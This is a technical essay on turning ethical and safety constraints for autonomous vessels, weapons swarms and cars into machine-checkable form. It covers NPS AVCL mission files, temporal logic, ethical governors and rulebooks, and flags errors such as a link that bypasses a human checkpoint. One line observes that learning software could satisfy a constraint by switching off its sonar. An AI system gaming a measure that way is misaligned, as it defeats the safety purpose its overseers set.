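| title, description, phase | "Rendezvous with Sailor", "Go directly to best known location", "Locate" | Explain the goal to people |
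| nextOnSuccess | Goal4 | Leads to tracking the sailor |
| nextOnFailure | Goal3 | Leads to a wider search |
| nextOnException | Goal5 | Leads to the recovery point |
| Search | Around a point, with a required probability of detection of 0.5 | Gives the task and how thorough it must be |
| Target | "Sailor in water" | Names what to look for |
| OperatingArea | Latitude 0, longitude 0 | Gives the place |
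| Duration | 6,000 seconds | Gives the time for the goal |

Goal 1 also has reporting criteria, which require the drone to report when it starts, at intervals, when its status changes and when it finishes.

The file is a template with placeholder coordinates of latitude 0, longitude 0, which is in the Gulf of Guinea. An officer would have to replace those, and should also ask whether a 50 per cent chance of detection is good enough for a person in the water. Goal 1 contains a position that looks real. A comment beside it gives a longitude west of Greenwich, near Monterey, but the value in the field has no minus sign. Software that follows the usual convention of treating positive longitudes as east would place the launch off the coast of China.

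According to the *element Goal* page, the mission is complete after a goal if that goal has no successor for the outcome that occurs. If a planner forgets to fill in the failure branch, the mission therefore counts as complete when the goal fails.

In this file, the title that people read for a goal does not always match the task element that software reads. Goal 8 has the title "Halt and await further orders", but its task element is a rendezvous with the recovery ship, so a drone that followed the element would fly to the ship.

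### Which constraints the files contain

*SailorOverboard.xml* follows AVCL 3.0. The Naval Postgraduate School's *element AVCL* dates this version to October 2019 and describes it as support for ethical control. Yet the file contains no constraint element. The mission's main ethical constraint, to keep out of the rescuers' way, appears only in the description of Goal 4: "Watch closely, not to interfere with rescue operations". An officer understands this instruction, but it contains no distance or altitude that the drone's software could compare with a sensor reading.

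The orders for the pirate mission in *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) also require the vehicle to stay "Beyond range of small arms" while it follows the merchant ship, without giving a distance in metres. A rifle and a heavy machine gun would require quite different distances.

Permissions are closer to being enforceable by a machine, because the file makes them goals. Before the vehicle may warn the pirates, it must complete a goal named "Confirm IFFNU classifications", in which a commander confirms which vessels are friend, foe, neutral or unknown. If this goal succeeds, the warnings begin, and if it fails, the vehicle goes back to following the ship. The weakness is that the task element only requires the vehicle to monitor transmissions and contact the commander. If the commander answers "no", the vehicle has still contacted him successfully. The orders do not specify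 whether it should then report success or failure, so the result depends on how somebody programmed the behaviour.

A checkpoint also protects people only if every path to the attack goes through it. In the safer version of the hospital-ship mission, the robots are supposed to classify the source of the signals and ask a person before they attack. Brutzman (2020), in the description in *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*, credits "Ethical Control constraints" with preventing a mistaken counterattack. But the success branch of goal 24, "Move to Threat", leads to goal 27, the attack. No path leads to goals 25 and 26, the classification and the human checkpoint, so a swarm that executed the file as written would attack without asking anybody.

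This is probably a mistake in a single link, since changing 27 to 25 would restore the intended order. Nothing suggests that anyone has loaded the file into an armed vehicle, but the mistake is still serious because the file is meant to demonstrate ethical control. It is also easy to overlook, since the titles are in the right order from top to bottom.

AVCL 3.1, dated July 2022, provides a list for constraints. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *complexType agendaConstraintListType*, the list can contain risks, areas to avoid, and routes into and out of the operating area.

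The risks come from the checklist by Stumborg and colleagues, which turned concerns about autonomous weapons into questions. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *simpleType dadmRiskElementNames*, each risk name stands for one of these questions, such as whether all parties are using the same risk management framework. The school's *element Risk* requires a name and a free-text account of what the mission commander has considered and done about the risk. Reviewers can use this account as a record of the commander's reasoning, signed off before launch, but the vehicle cannot test it.

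By contrast, a vehicle can check its position against an area to avoid. The Naval Postgraduate School's *complexType areaElementType* allows the area to be a circle, rectangle, polygon or other shape, with optional limits on depth or altitude. For Constraint 4, the planner draws a polygon that extends 1,000 metres to either side of the shipping lane and limits it to the top 20 metres of water. A vehicle that stays out of this volume is either far enough from the lane or deep enough to satisfy the constraint.

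Constraint 4 applies only to Goals 1 to 4, but the Naval Postgraduate School's *element ConstraintList* attaches the list to the whole set of goals, so the polygon would remain in force during the return. A vehicle could then be unable to surface at a recovery position near the lane. The planner could instead draw each goal's operating area to exclude the lane, but then the orders would no longer show why the boundary is where it is.

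The list has no field for the other five constraints. Constraint 6 concerns moving boats, whose positions the planner does not know when drawing the areas. Constraints 1, 2, 3 and 5 concern the condition of the vehicle. A planner could enter all five as text. The Naval Postgraduate School slides on civil constraints mark safe navigation and transit as something AVCL can define and the group's simulator, AUV Workbench, can test. That is fair for a fixed area, but code outside the constraint list has to test most of this mission's constraints.

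### The same constraint in other notations

Other researchers have concentrated on writing the constraints. Their notations are easier to compare if constraint 6 is given a deadline and an exception. With these added, the vehicle must start to move away within 30 seconds if a detected boat comes within 1,000 metres, unless the contact is the second vehicle, which it has orders to meet. The deadline matters because a boat at 20 knots covers about 300 metres in that time. The exception is needed because the second vehicle may show up as a surface contact if it is waiting at the surface in area C.

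| Notation | The constraint |
|---|---|
| SLEEC rule | when ContactTooClose then MoveAway within 30 seconds unless contactIsPartner |
| Temporal-logic pattern | Always: if tooClose and not partner, then eventually movingAway |
| Behaviour tree | At each cycle, continue the goal if no contact is too close or the contact is the partner; otherwise move away |
| Ethical governor | Prohibited: any action for which courseTooClose and not partner is true |

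**SLEEC rules**, which Calinescu and colleagues use for their care robot, have a small fixed vocabulary. "When" introduces the event that triggers a rule, "then" the required response, "within" the deadline, and "unless" the circumstances that cancel or change the response. The notation's main advantage is that a fisherman or a lawyer can read the rule in the table and object to it. The notation also has a natural place for the deadline and the exception, and a writer can add further exceptions one after another. Researchers have built tools that translate such rules into formal models and check them for conflicts.

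A SLEEC rule starts from an event, but constraint 6 is a condition that must always hold, so the writer has to invent an event, here the moment at which a contact becomes too close. The rule then governs what the vehicle does after the limit is broken, and a further rule has to keep it from approaching. The rule also doesn't specify what the mission does next if moving away makes the search impossible. Calinescu and colleagues and *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* both appeared in 2026, so work on the notation is active, but it is still mostly research on prototypes.

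Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe a whole course of events. Engineers make mistakes when they write these formulas by hand, so Claudio Menghi and colleagues catalogued 22 patterns for common requirements in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019). These requirements include visiting places in order, avoiding a place and reacting to an event. Each pattern pairs an English description with a template formula. Constraint 6 in its original form is a plain avoidance pattern that requires the vehicle never to get too close during Goals 1 to 4.

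The formulas are precise enough for existing model checkers and planners to use directly. But "eventually" has no deadline, so a vehicle that stayed beside the fishing boat for an hour and then moved off would satisfy the formula in the table. Expressing the 30-second limit requires a logic that can represent time limits, such as signal temporal logic, which can also handle the distance as a number. Exceptions are added to the formula as extra conditions, and after three or four, few officers could read it. The patterns are most useful to engineers who already intend to use a model checker.

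A behaviour tree describes how a robot chooses its actions. The program runs through the tree many times a second, starting from the root, and each part returns success, failure or "running". A sequence runs its parts in order until one fails, and a fallback tries its parts in order until one succeeds. For constraint 6, the designer puts a fallback before the search. The fallback checks whether all contacts are far enough away, then whether the close contact is the partner, and moves the vehicle away only if both checks fail.

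The program repeats the checks continually, so an approaching boat interrupts the search within a fraction of a second, and the search can resume once the boat has gone. In the NPS orders, an exception ends the goal permanently. Behaviour trees also have much better tool support than the other notations here, including graphical editors and open-source libraries. Nav2, the widely used navigation software for the Robot Operating System, uses behaviour trees to run its navigation tasks.

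A tree does not distinguish constraints from the rest of the plan. A check for civilians looks like a check for low battery, and the tree is still valid if the designer includes the civilian check in one branch but forgets it in another. A violated constraint and an unsuccessful search also both return "failure". The NPS group introduced its third outcome to avoid this confusion.

**The ethical governor.** Arkin's ethical governor is software designed to block unlawful attacks by a robot. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the motors or weapons that would carry it out. It stores each constraint as a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the laws of war or the rules of engagement, a description for human readers, an on/off switch, and a logical condition. One constraint prohibits an attack if the robot has identified the target and the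 target is close to a cultural landmark.

When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor checks the prohibitions and suppresses the attack if the condition of any one of them is true. It then checks for an obligation, such as an order to engage this kind of target, and suppresses the attack if there is none. If the attack passes both tests, a further step searches for the weapon and firing position that would neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If every option would do too much damage or break a prohibition, the attack does not go ahead. The governor also reports to the operator which constraints blocked the attack.

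Requiring an obligation as well as the absence of a prohibition is a sound default for weapons, because the vehicle holds fire in any situation the writers forgot to mention. The same default works badly for constraint 6. A search vehicle has no standing obligation to turn left, so the governor would block the turn. If a ship is approaching, it may run down a vehicle that does nothing. A governor for navigation would need to default to a safe manoeuvre instead.

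The governor's propositional logic cannot express a deadline, although the program re-evaluates the evidence each time the robot proposes an action. A writer can handle exceptions by adding conditions. Arkin's group built the governor as a prototype in a simulator, and it assumes that the robot can identify its targets accurately. Mission planners do not appear to have adopted it.

### Choosing a notation

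AVCL is the only one of these notations designed for an officer to approve a whole mission. Build scripts from the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) check mission files against the language definition and convert them into a format for logical checking. In October 2022, Brutzman (2022) stored *SailorOverboard.xml* as a template for an NPS course on networked autonomous systems, which is evidence that AVCL is used in teaching but does not show that a fleet uses it.

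The NPS group prefers explicit goals to general rules because it came to regard reasoning from rules as dangerous. Its underwater vehicle Phoenix, built in the 1990s, worked out its missions by logical inference from rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the group had no way to prove that the rules were right. The group argues that nobody can predict what a vehicle will do if its rules contain a contradiction, and it cites in support Gödel's 1931 theorem that no consistent set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic.

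The theorem supports the argument only weakly, because a mission with a finite list of yes-or-no conditions is much simpler than arithmetic, and a computer can check such a list completely for contradictions. The practical worry is better founded, because an officer can follow five goals and their branches but cannot easily foresee what a planner will do with forty rules. This is a reason not to let rules generate the mission, but not a reason to avoid using them to limit a mission whose goals and branches a person has already approved.

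Planners can therefore combine the notations. They could agree with the fishermen on a SLEEC rule for constraint 6, attach it to Goals 1 to 4 in the AVCL file, and use a behaviour tree inside each goal to make the vehicle turn away. For this, AVCL would need a constraint element with a measured quantity (distance to the nearest detected contact), a limit (at least 1,000 metres), the goals it covers, any exceptions (the partner vehicle) and a deadline (30 seconds). AVCL already has a branch for when the vehicle cannot comply.

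## Making each constraint measurable

A constraint element in AVCL would help only if the planner could fill in its fields. The orders for the search-and-sample mission require navigation accuracy within "acceptable limits", which no vehicle or test team can check. The planner has to turn each constraint into a measurement before filling in the fields.

Making a constraint measurable means specifying the quantity and its unit, the threshold, the period over which the condition must hold, the sensor that supplies the value, and the tolerable error in that value. The planner should also record who or what can judge the result. A simulator has the true position of every simulated boat, while a real vehicle has only its sensor readings. A person can inspect equipment before launch but cannot watch a vehicle under water.

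| Constraint | Quantity and threshold | Period | Source and permitted error | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Position | Position error of at most 200 m | Whole mission | Navigation software's own estimate, checked against satellite fixes | Simulator; vehicle only by estimate |
| 2. Safety equipment | No failed device on a written list | Whole mission, tested every 10 minutes | Built-in tests; at most 1 fault in 100 missed | Technician before launch, then vehicle |
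| 3. Mission systems | No failed device on a second list | Goals 1 to 3, tested every 10 minutes | Built-in tests; at most 1 fault in 100 missed | Technician before launch, then vehicle |
| 4. Shipping lanes | At least 1,000 m to the side or 20 m deep | Every moment of Goals 1 to 4 | Position within 200 m, depth within 0.5 m | Simulator; vehicle within its errors |
| 5. Detection | At least 95% of vessels within 5,000 m | Whole mission | Trials with boats at known positions | Trial team; vehicle can check only that its sonar works |
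| 6. Contacts | At least 1,000 m from the nearest detected contact | Every moment of Goals 1 to 4 | Sonar range within 100 m | Simulator; vehicle within its errors |

The limits of 1,000, 5,000 and 20 metres come from the NPS orders. The other numbers are examples of what a planner might write.

The threshold for constraint 1 can come from constraint 4. Suppose the planner draws a search pattern that stays at least 1,200 metres from the shipping lane. The vehicle's position estimate can then be wrong by up to 200 metres before the vehicle risks crossing the 1,000-metre limit undetected. Satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so the error grows with time. If it grows by 50 metres an hour, the vehicle needs a satellite fix at least every four hours. But the vehicle can only estimate this error, and the estimate will be too low if the vehicle meets an unexpected current.

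Constraint 5 concerns a capability. A vehicle with a faulty sonar may report no contacts, just as it would in an empty sea. The planner therefore needs a detection probability for vessels of a specified size in a specified sea state. AVCL already has a field for this probability in search tasks. The planner also needs a limit on false alarms, because a sonar could achieve perfect detection by reporting ships in every direction.

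A team has to establish the detection probability before the mission. To be 95 per cent confident that the sonar detects at least 95 per cent of vessels, the team needs 59 test passes without a miss, because a sonar with a detection rate of exactly 95 per cent would detect the vessel on all 59 passes less than one time in twenty (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). The team would need more passes for each sea state the vehicle may meet.

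Constraints 2 and 3 need lists of devices. A built-in test covers most of these devices, but not the emergency weight that a vehicle drops in order to float to the surface. Fully testing the release would end the mission, so a technician has to check it beforehand.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Once a constraint has numbers, a program can read the vehicle's recorded track and calculate whether the constraint held. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such conditions. It joins comparisons such as "depth ≥ 20 m" with "and", "or" and "not", and adds time operators such as "always during Goal 1" and "eventually within 30 seconds". The time limit on "eventually" is what the temporal-logic pattern for constraint 6 lacked. In STL, constraint 4 is:

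Always, during Goals 1 to 4: (distance from lane ≥ 1,000 m) or (depth ≥ 20 m)

STL also gives a number, called robustness, that measures by how much the vehicle satisfied the condition (if positive) or violated it (if negative).

| Condition | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Quantity ≥ threshold | Quantity minus threshold |
| Not A | Robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two |
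| A or B | The larger of the two |
| Always A | The smallest value of A in the period |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A in the period |

Constraint 4 sets a limit of 1,000 metres for the lane and 20 metres for depth. To make the two margins comparable, the planner divides each by its own limit, which gives (distance − 1,000) / 1,000 for the lane and (depth − 20) / 20 for depth.

| Distance from lane | Depth | Lane margin | Depth margin | Larger margin | Larger margin in unscaled metres |
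|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 m | 5 m | 0.4 | −0.75 | 0.4 | 400 |
| 900 m | 26 m | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 950 m | 18 m | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −2 |

At each moment, the program takes the larger of the two margins, because the vehicle needs only one to be positive. It then takes the smallest of those values over time, because the constraint must always hold. The result is −0.05, which means the vehicle violated the constraint.

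The verdict is the same in unscaled metres, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, but the sizes are misleading. An engineer who reads "−2 metres" might think the vehicle strayed two metres too close to the lane, when it was 50 metres too close and the two metres refer to depth. The sizes matter even more to software that looks for the lowest robustness, such as falsification tools that search simulated situations for a violation, because depth would dominate the search if robustness were in metres.

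Another way to make margins comparable is to convert them to seconds, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do in *Staying on Spec* by dividing distances by a vessel's maximum speed. If the underwater vehicle can move sideways at 2 metres a second and change depth at 0.5, its margin is 200 seconds in the first sample and only 12 in the second, so by this measure the second was much closer to a violation. Converting to seconds is useful for judging how quickly things could go wrong, while dividing by the threshold is useful for comparing violations with their legal limits.

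Robustness measures only the worst moment, so a vehicle that is 50 metres too close for one second scores the same as one that stays that close for an hour. It also misses whatever happens between samples. A vehicle that moves at 2 metres a second and records its position once a minute can travel 120 metres between samples.

Sensor error turns the single number into a range. If the sonar puts a boat at 1,060 metres and may be off by up to 100 metres, the true distance is between 960 and 1,160 metres, and the scaled robustness of constraint 6 is between −0.04 and 0.16. The vehicle may or may not have violated the constraint, so a monitor should report the result as undecided.

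Dietrich and colleagues calculate such ranges for the near future. They recorded how waves disturb a vessel, then ran many simulations with those disturbances to estimate the set of states the other vessel could reach. The range runs from the lowest to the highest robustness over that set and has a stated probability of being right. In simulation and in tank-scale experiments with vessels 1 and 2.6 metres long, their monitor detected risks better than ordinary STL and a common risk measure did, especially in waves. But the stated probability depends on the recorded disturbances. The researchers use the largest ones they observed as limits, so a bigger wave at sea could push a vessel outside the predicted set.

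### When a violation is impending

In the NPS orders, an exception also covers a constraint that the vehicle is about to violate. Constraint 6 therefore needs a second distance, at which the vehicle must act. Suppose a boat approaches at 5 metres a second, the vehicle needs 60 seconds to get out of its way, and the sonar may be wrong by 100 metres:

distance to act = distance to keep + closing speed × manoeuvre time + sensor error = 1,000 + 5 × 60 + 100 = 1,400 m

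At 1,400 metres the vehicle must start to turn away or report an exception.

By this calculation, the SLEEC version of constraint 6 triggers too late. It triggers at 1,000 metres and gives the vehicle 30 seconds to start moving. With the same boat, the gap would shrink for 90 seconds, and the boat could then be 550 metres away, or 450 if the sonar was wrong. To allow the vehicle those 30 seconds, the trigger has to be at 1,550 metres.

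The closing speed is the hardest number to choose. A ship at 20 knots covers about 10 metres a second, which raises the distance to 1,700 metres. If a planner assumes that speed for every contact, the vehicle will interrupt its search even when a slow boat poses no threat. The vehicle could instead use each boat's measured speed to calculate the distance, but that measurement adds its own error.

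### Navigation rules in temporal logic

Compliance with the collision regulations (COLREGS) is harder to measure than a distance because the rules require different manoeuvres from different vessels. In most encounters, one vessel must give way and the other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed. In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, Krasowski and Althoff (2021) converted the rules for two power-driven vessels into six formulas in metric temporal logic, which has time limits like those of STL. They calculated only whether a vessel complied.

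| Rule | Measurable version |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | No collision possible within 300 seconds if both vessels hold course and speed |
| Safe speed | Between 0 and 20 metres a second |
| Crossing | If a vessel to starboard is on a collision course for 60 seconds, turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 120 seconds of the start |
| Head-on | The same turn, by both vessels |
| Overtaking | The same size of turn, to either side, by the faster vessel behind |
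| Stand-on | Turn by less than 10 degrees until the situation ends |

Under the last four rules, two vessels are on a collision course if they could collide within 420 seconds. Two vessels approaching at right angles, each at 15 knots, would reach this threshold about 4,500 metres apart. Krasowski and Althoff based such numbers on the regulations and expert knowledge, and note that 420 seconds may be too cautious near the shore.

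Krasowski and Althoff tested the formulas on radio position reports from 1,298 vessels off three parts of the US coast in January 2019. On average, 98 per cent of the vessels obeyed all six. They expected a high rate because vessels on the open sea have plenty of room. The figure is weaker evidence for the formulas than it looks, because each give-way rule has the form "if this situation arises, then turn", so a vessel that never meets the situation counts as compliant.

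The formulas also assume deep water, good visibility, no marked channels and only power-driven vessels. Krasowski and Althoff left out the rule for last-minute manoeuvres because it depends too much on the situation. A later paper, *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), added a formal emergency rule. It also used the formulas to block every action that would break the rules while a simulated vessel learned by trial and error and when it was tested afterwards. In the paper's tests, this vessel always complied with the formal rules and never collided. Vessels that learned without the block, including some that received information about the rules, often broke them and collided even after training.

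More recent work uses STL, which can also measure the margin by which a rule is met or broken. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) states three give-way rules in STL and keeps the requirement that an encounter persist before the duty to turn begins. Dietrich and colleagues use a similar requirement for their small vessels, but their window runs from 1 to 2.5 seconds ahead. A rule's structure can therefore be reused for a different vessel, with new numbers.

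Road rules have gone through the same process. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) takes the details of its rules from German law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, which are useful because judges have to decide what vague words mean in particular cases. *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules* expresses an industry model of safe driving in STL and reports that a program can monitor compliance with it efficiently even in heavy traffic.

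### Sharing out the risk of a collision

A car in traffic cannot keep a kilometre from everyone else. Every path it takes puts somebody at some risk, so its software has to measure how much risk each person bears. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, generate many possible paths for a car and calculate, for each path and each road user:

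risk = probability of a collision × harm

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on the probability of a serious injury, that the researchers fitted to US crash records. It depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 10 metres a second hits the back of a 90-kilogram cyclist riding at 5, the formula gives a change in speed of 4.7 metres a second for the cyclist and 0.3 for the car. The researchers deliberately excluded age, gender and damage to property.

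The software sets aside any path above a maximum acceptable risk as long as a better one exists. It might stay behind a cyclist, for instance, if overtaking would be too risky. It then compares the remaining paths by a cost that includes comfort, travel time and risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
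| J_B | Bayes | Average risk over all road users |
| J_E | Equality | Average difference in risk between two road users |
| J_M | Maximin | The greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely |
| J_R | Responsibility | A deduction for risk to people who helped create it, for example by breaking a traffic rule |

The weights w determine how much each principle counts, and the principles can conflict. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on any of three paths, the greatest possible harm is the same on each, and nobody has broken a rule. The risks below are in thousandths.

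| Path | Risk to car's occupant | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The software chooses B, which shares the risk more equally for a slightly higher average. But it also ranks C above A, although C is worse for the occupant and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With these two terms, the problem disappears if equality has less than half the weight of the average, because raising the lowest risk then always worsens the average term by more than it improves the equality term. The choice of weight is therefore an ethical decision, although it appears technical.

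Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight when they tested the software in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical version produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, while raising the car's own risk by a smaller amount. But in the accidents that occurred, the ethical and selfish versions caused similar harm to other road users, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

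The researchers want society to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and do not propose values for either. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) addresses whose risk the software should minimise, and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. It also acknowledges that driving ethics is hard to define objectively, and therefore hard to measure and control.

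### Priorities when constraints conflict

Sometimes a vehicle cannot satisfy all its constraints. Suppose the underwater vehicle is searching in water 18 metres deep, between a shipping lane and an approaching fishing boat. One path keeps it 1,200 metres from the lane but only 700 from the boat, which violates constraint 6 by 0.3. The other keeps it 1,000 metres from the boat but only 900 from the lane at a depth of 15 metres, which violates constraint 4 by 0.1. The NPS orders require the vehicle to report an exception and go to Goal 4. But both constraints also apply to Goal 4, and the orders do not specify which one to violate on the way.

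*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked one.

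If constraint 6 ranks above constraint 4, the vehicle should move away from the boat. If the order is reversed, it should keep away from the lane. If the planner leaves the two unranked, the rulebook ranks neither path above the other, and the vehicle's software may choose either. This is reasonable if the planner has no preference, but dangerous if the planner overlooked the conflict.

The score determines what the vehicle does once a violation is unavoidable. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess, because a yes-or-no score would stay the same even if the car slowed down after breaking the limit. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to the person's body.

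In one of their experiments, changing the ranking changed which vehicle the car hit. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second, too close for it to stop. One was in the oncoming lane, and the other was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking protects the manufacturer from blame but makes the impact harder. Some people would defend it, since drivers who keep to their own lane should be able to rely on others not swerving into them, but manufacturers shouldn't make that choice privately. Censi and colleagues also want public debate and regulation to settle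 priorities on safety and liability.

Under strict ranking, the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If constraint 6 ranks first, the vehicle should go 500 metres further towards the shipping lane to get one metre further from a fishing boat. Planners can avoid this by giving rules in a rulebook equal rank and combining them with weights, but they then have to choose the weights. Rulebooks may also have to be large. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use and estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

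At sea, the collision regulations (COLREGS) can impose conflicting duties because they cover vessels only in pairs. A vessel being overtaken must hold its course (stand on), but it must turn (give way) if a third vessel crosses from starboard. These conflicts have become more urgent because an international code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, requires them to follow the COLREGS. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) rank avoiding a collision above both duties but, like the regulations, do not rank the two duties against each other. Their software then looks for a set of paths in which no vessel could do better by changing only its own path.

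In seven simulated encounters of two to four vessels, none collided. In one encounter, three vessels approached one another in a triangle, each with a duty to give way to one neighbour and hold course for the other. All three turned to starboard, breaking their duty to hold course.

Lercher and colleagues classify every violation in these encounters as "forced", which means only that the vessel could not have reduced it by changing its own path without doing worse on a rule of higher or unranked priority. Two vessels might still have avoided a forced violation by changing course together. Because the two duties are unranked, a large violation of one also counts as forced if reducing it would have caused even a tiny loss on the other. The audit still gives an investigator something definite to examine. When the researchers made one vessel head straight for its goal at full speed, the audit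 identified that vessel in three of four cases. In the fourth, the vessel had broken no rule because it had a duty to hold its course.

### The objection that measurement loses the norm

One objection to all these methods is that engineers measure what is easy and then mistake it for what matters. Don Brutzman and Curtis Blais of the NPS group made a similar point in an abstract for a 2022 symposium on ethical metrics, available on the Naval Postgraduate School project page. They wrote that gaps in applied AI commonly begin with "Here are the measurements we know how to take", from which people draw overly broad conclusions. They propose asking first what a meaningful outcome would be for the system, then how to measure the signs of success and failure, and then how to build test suites that cover the system's whole life.

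The navigation formulas give the objection some support. The regulations leave safe speed to a mariner's judgement, but the formal rule allows any speed up to 20 metres a second, or 39 knots. Krasowski and Althoff justify this limit for the quiet open sea in good visibility, but if someone reused the formula in a foggy strait, a ship could comply fully while travelling dangerously fast. The 20-degree turn rule can also reject a safe manoeuvre. It exists so that other vessels can see the turn, yet a vessel that removed the danger after 70 seconds with an obvious turn of 15 degrees would violate the formula.

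Software that learns to score well makes the problem worse, since it may learn to satisfy the measure without following the norm. For example, it could satisfy constraint 6 by switching off the sonar.

One reply is that a vehicle cannot follow a norm that nobody has turned into a measurement. It cannot act on "take care near fishing boats", but it can obey a limit of 1,000 metres, even if the number is imperfect. This is a good reason to measure what the vehicle has to enforce, but it does not show that the vehicle should enforce every norm. If the only available measure is bad, the planner can leave the decision to a person or not send the vehicle.

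Planners can also use several measures that cover one another's gaps, as constraint 5 does for constraint 6, but this works only for gaps that somebody has noticed.

The most convincing reply would be to test the measures against human judgement. A team could show experienced mariners a few hundred recorded encounters without the scores, ask which were unsafe, and compare the answers with the formulas' results. Encounters that the mariners call unsafe but that satisfy the formulas would reveal missing conditions, and the opposite cases would reveal thresholds that are too strict. Krasowski and Althoff's comparison with real traffic is a partial version of this test. It shows that ordinary seamanship rarely violates the formulas, but not how often a manoeuvre that a good mariner would call reckless would satisfy them.

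## Keeping the human-readable and machine-readable orders in agreement

Mission orders usually exist in at least two forms, a description for an officer and a file for the vehicle's software. The two can differ without anybody noticing, even in a short example by the people who designed the file's language. In 2017 the NPS group drafted an AVCL version of Goal 1, the search of area A, with a description beside it. The description gives search depths of 25 to 50 metres, but the file gives 25 to 75.

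Both ranges satisfy constraint 4, because a vehicle below 20 metres is deep enough to pass under shipping. The difference could still be dangerous. If the officer has told a submarine's crew that the water below 50 metres is free, the vehicle may be at 70 metres when the submarine passes through.

The description also rounds the latitude of the area's north-west corner from 36.69 to 36.7 degrees, a difference of about 1.1 kilometres. A planner who redrew the area from the description would move that corner by more than the 1,000 metres that constraint 4 requires between a shallow vehicle and a shipping lane.

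A syntax check accepts either depth, 50 or 75, because it compares the file with AVCL's language definition, which requires only a number in that field. The original version of XML Schema, the standard way to write such definitions, cannot compare two fields, so a check that relied on it would accept a minimum of 75 and a maximum of 25.

| Check | Would it find the depth mismatch? |
|---|---|
| Syntax check | No, because both numbers are valid |
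| Program that compares the numbers in the description and the file | Yes, because 50 appears only in the description and 75 only in the file |
| Comparison with the vehicle's depth rating | Only if the rating is less than 75 metres |
| Rehearsal at a keyboard | No, because the person reports only success, failure or an exception |
| Simulation | Only if the vehicle goes below 50 metres and somebody compares its track with the description |
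| New description generated from the file | Yes, if the officer remembers that he wanted 50 |

None of these checks can establish which number is right. Only the person who gave the order knows that.

### One text for the officer and the vehicle

The most direct remedy is for the vehicle to execute the same description the operator approved, as the NPS condition requires. This is stricter than the group's earlier position. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues proposed that a senior mission specialist approve the orders and robot specialists then generate the robot's version from them. The mission specialist would be accountable for errors in the approved orders but would not see errors the robot specialists added later.

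A single text is harder to read than a summary. The slides by Davis and colleagues show the goals first in structured English, described in a presenter's note as "Clumsy but readable", and then in a short XML version. Most officers could learn to read the XML in a few minutes, but it is only a sketch, because area "A" has no coordinates. The AVCL file that a vehicle would use adds positions, depths, probabilities and durations. The depth mismatch arose in these details, which also make the file tedious to review.

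AVCL also does not remove every translation. If a vehicle's own software doesn't read AVCL, the NPS condition depends on the converter, so somebody has to test the converter too.

Even a text that the vehicle executes word for word leaves much out. The AVCL vocabulary on the slides defines "search" as "To look for lost or unlocated objects or persons", which gives the purpose of the goal but not the path. One vehicle may search in parallel lines, while another explores cell by cell. The first may turn outside the search area to keep its lines straight. If the edge of area A is exactly 1,000 metres from the shipping lane, a turn that goes 40 metres beyond that edge at a depth of 10 metres breaks constraint 4, even though the officer read the same text that the vehicle executed.

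The NPS requirement to use only trusted behaviours helps if the vehicle's record covers the relevant aspects of each behaviour. For example, a search behaviour may have found every test object in a hundred trials but left the search area in most of them. A planner could therefore state briefly with each label how far outside its area the behaviour may take the vehicle, which depths it may use and when it may surface. The officer would then approve these limits along with the label.

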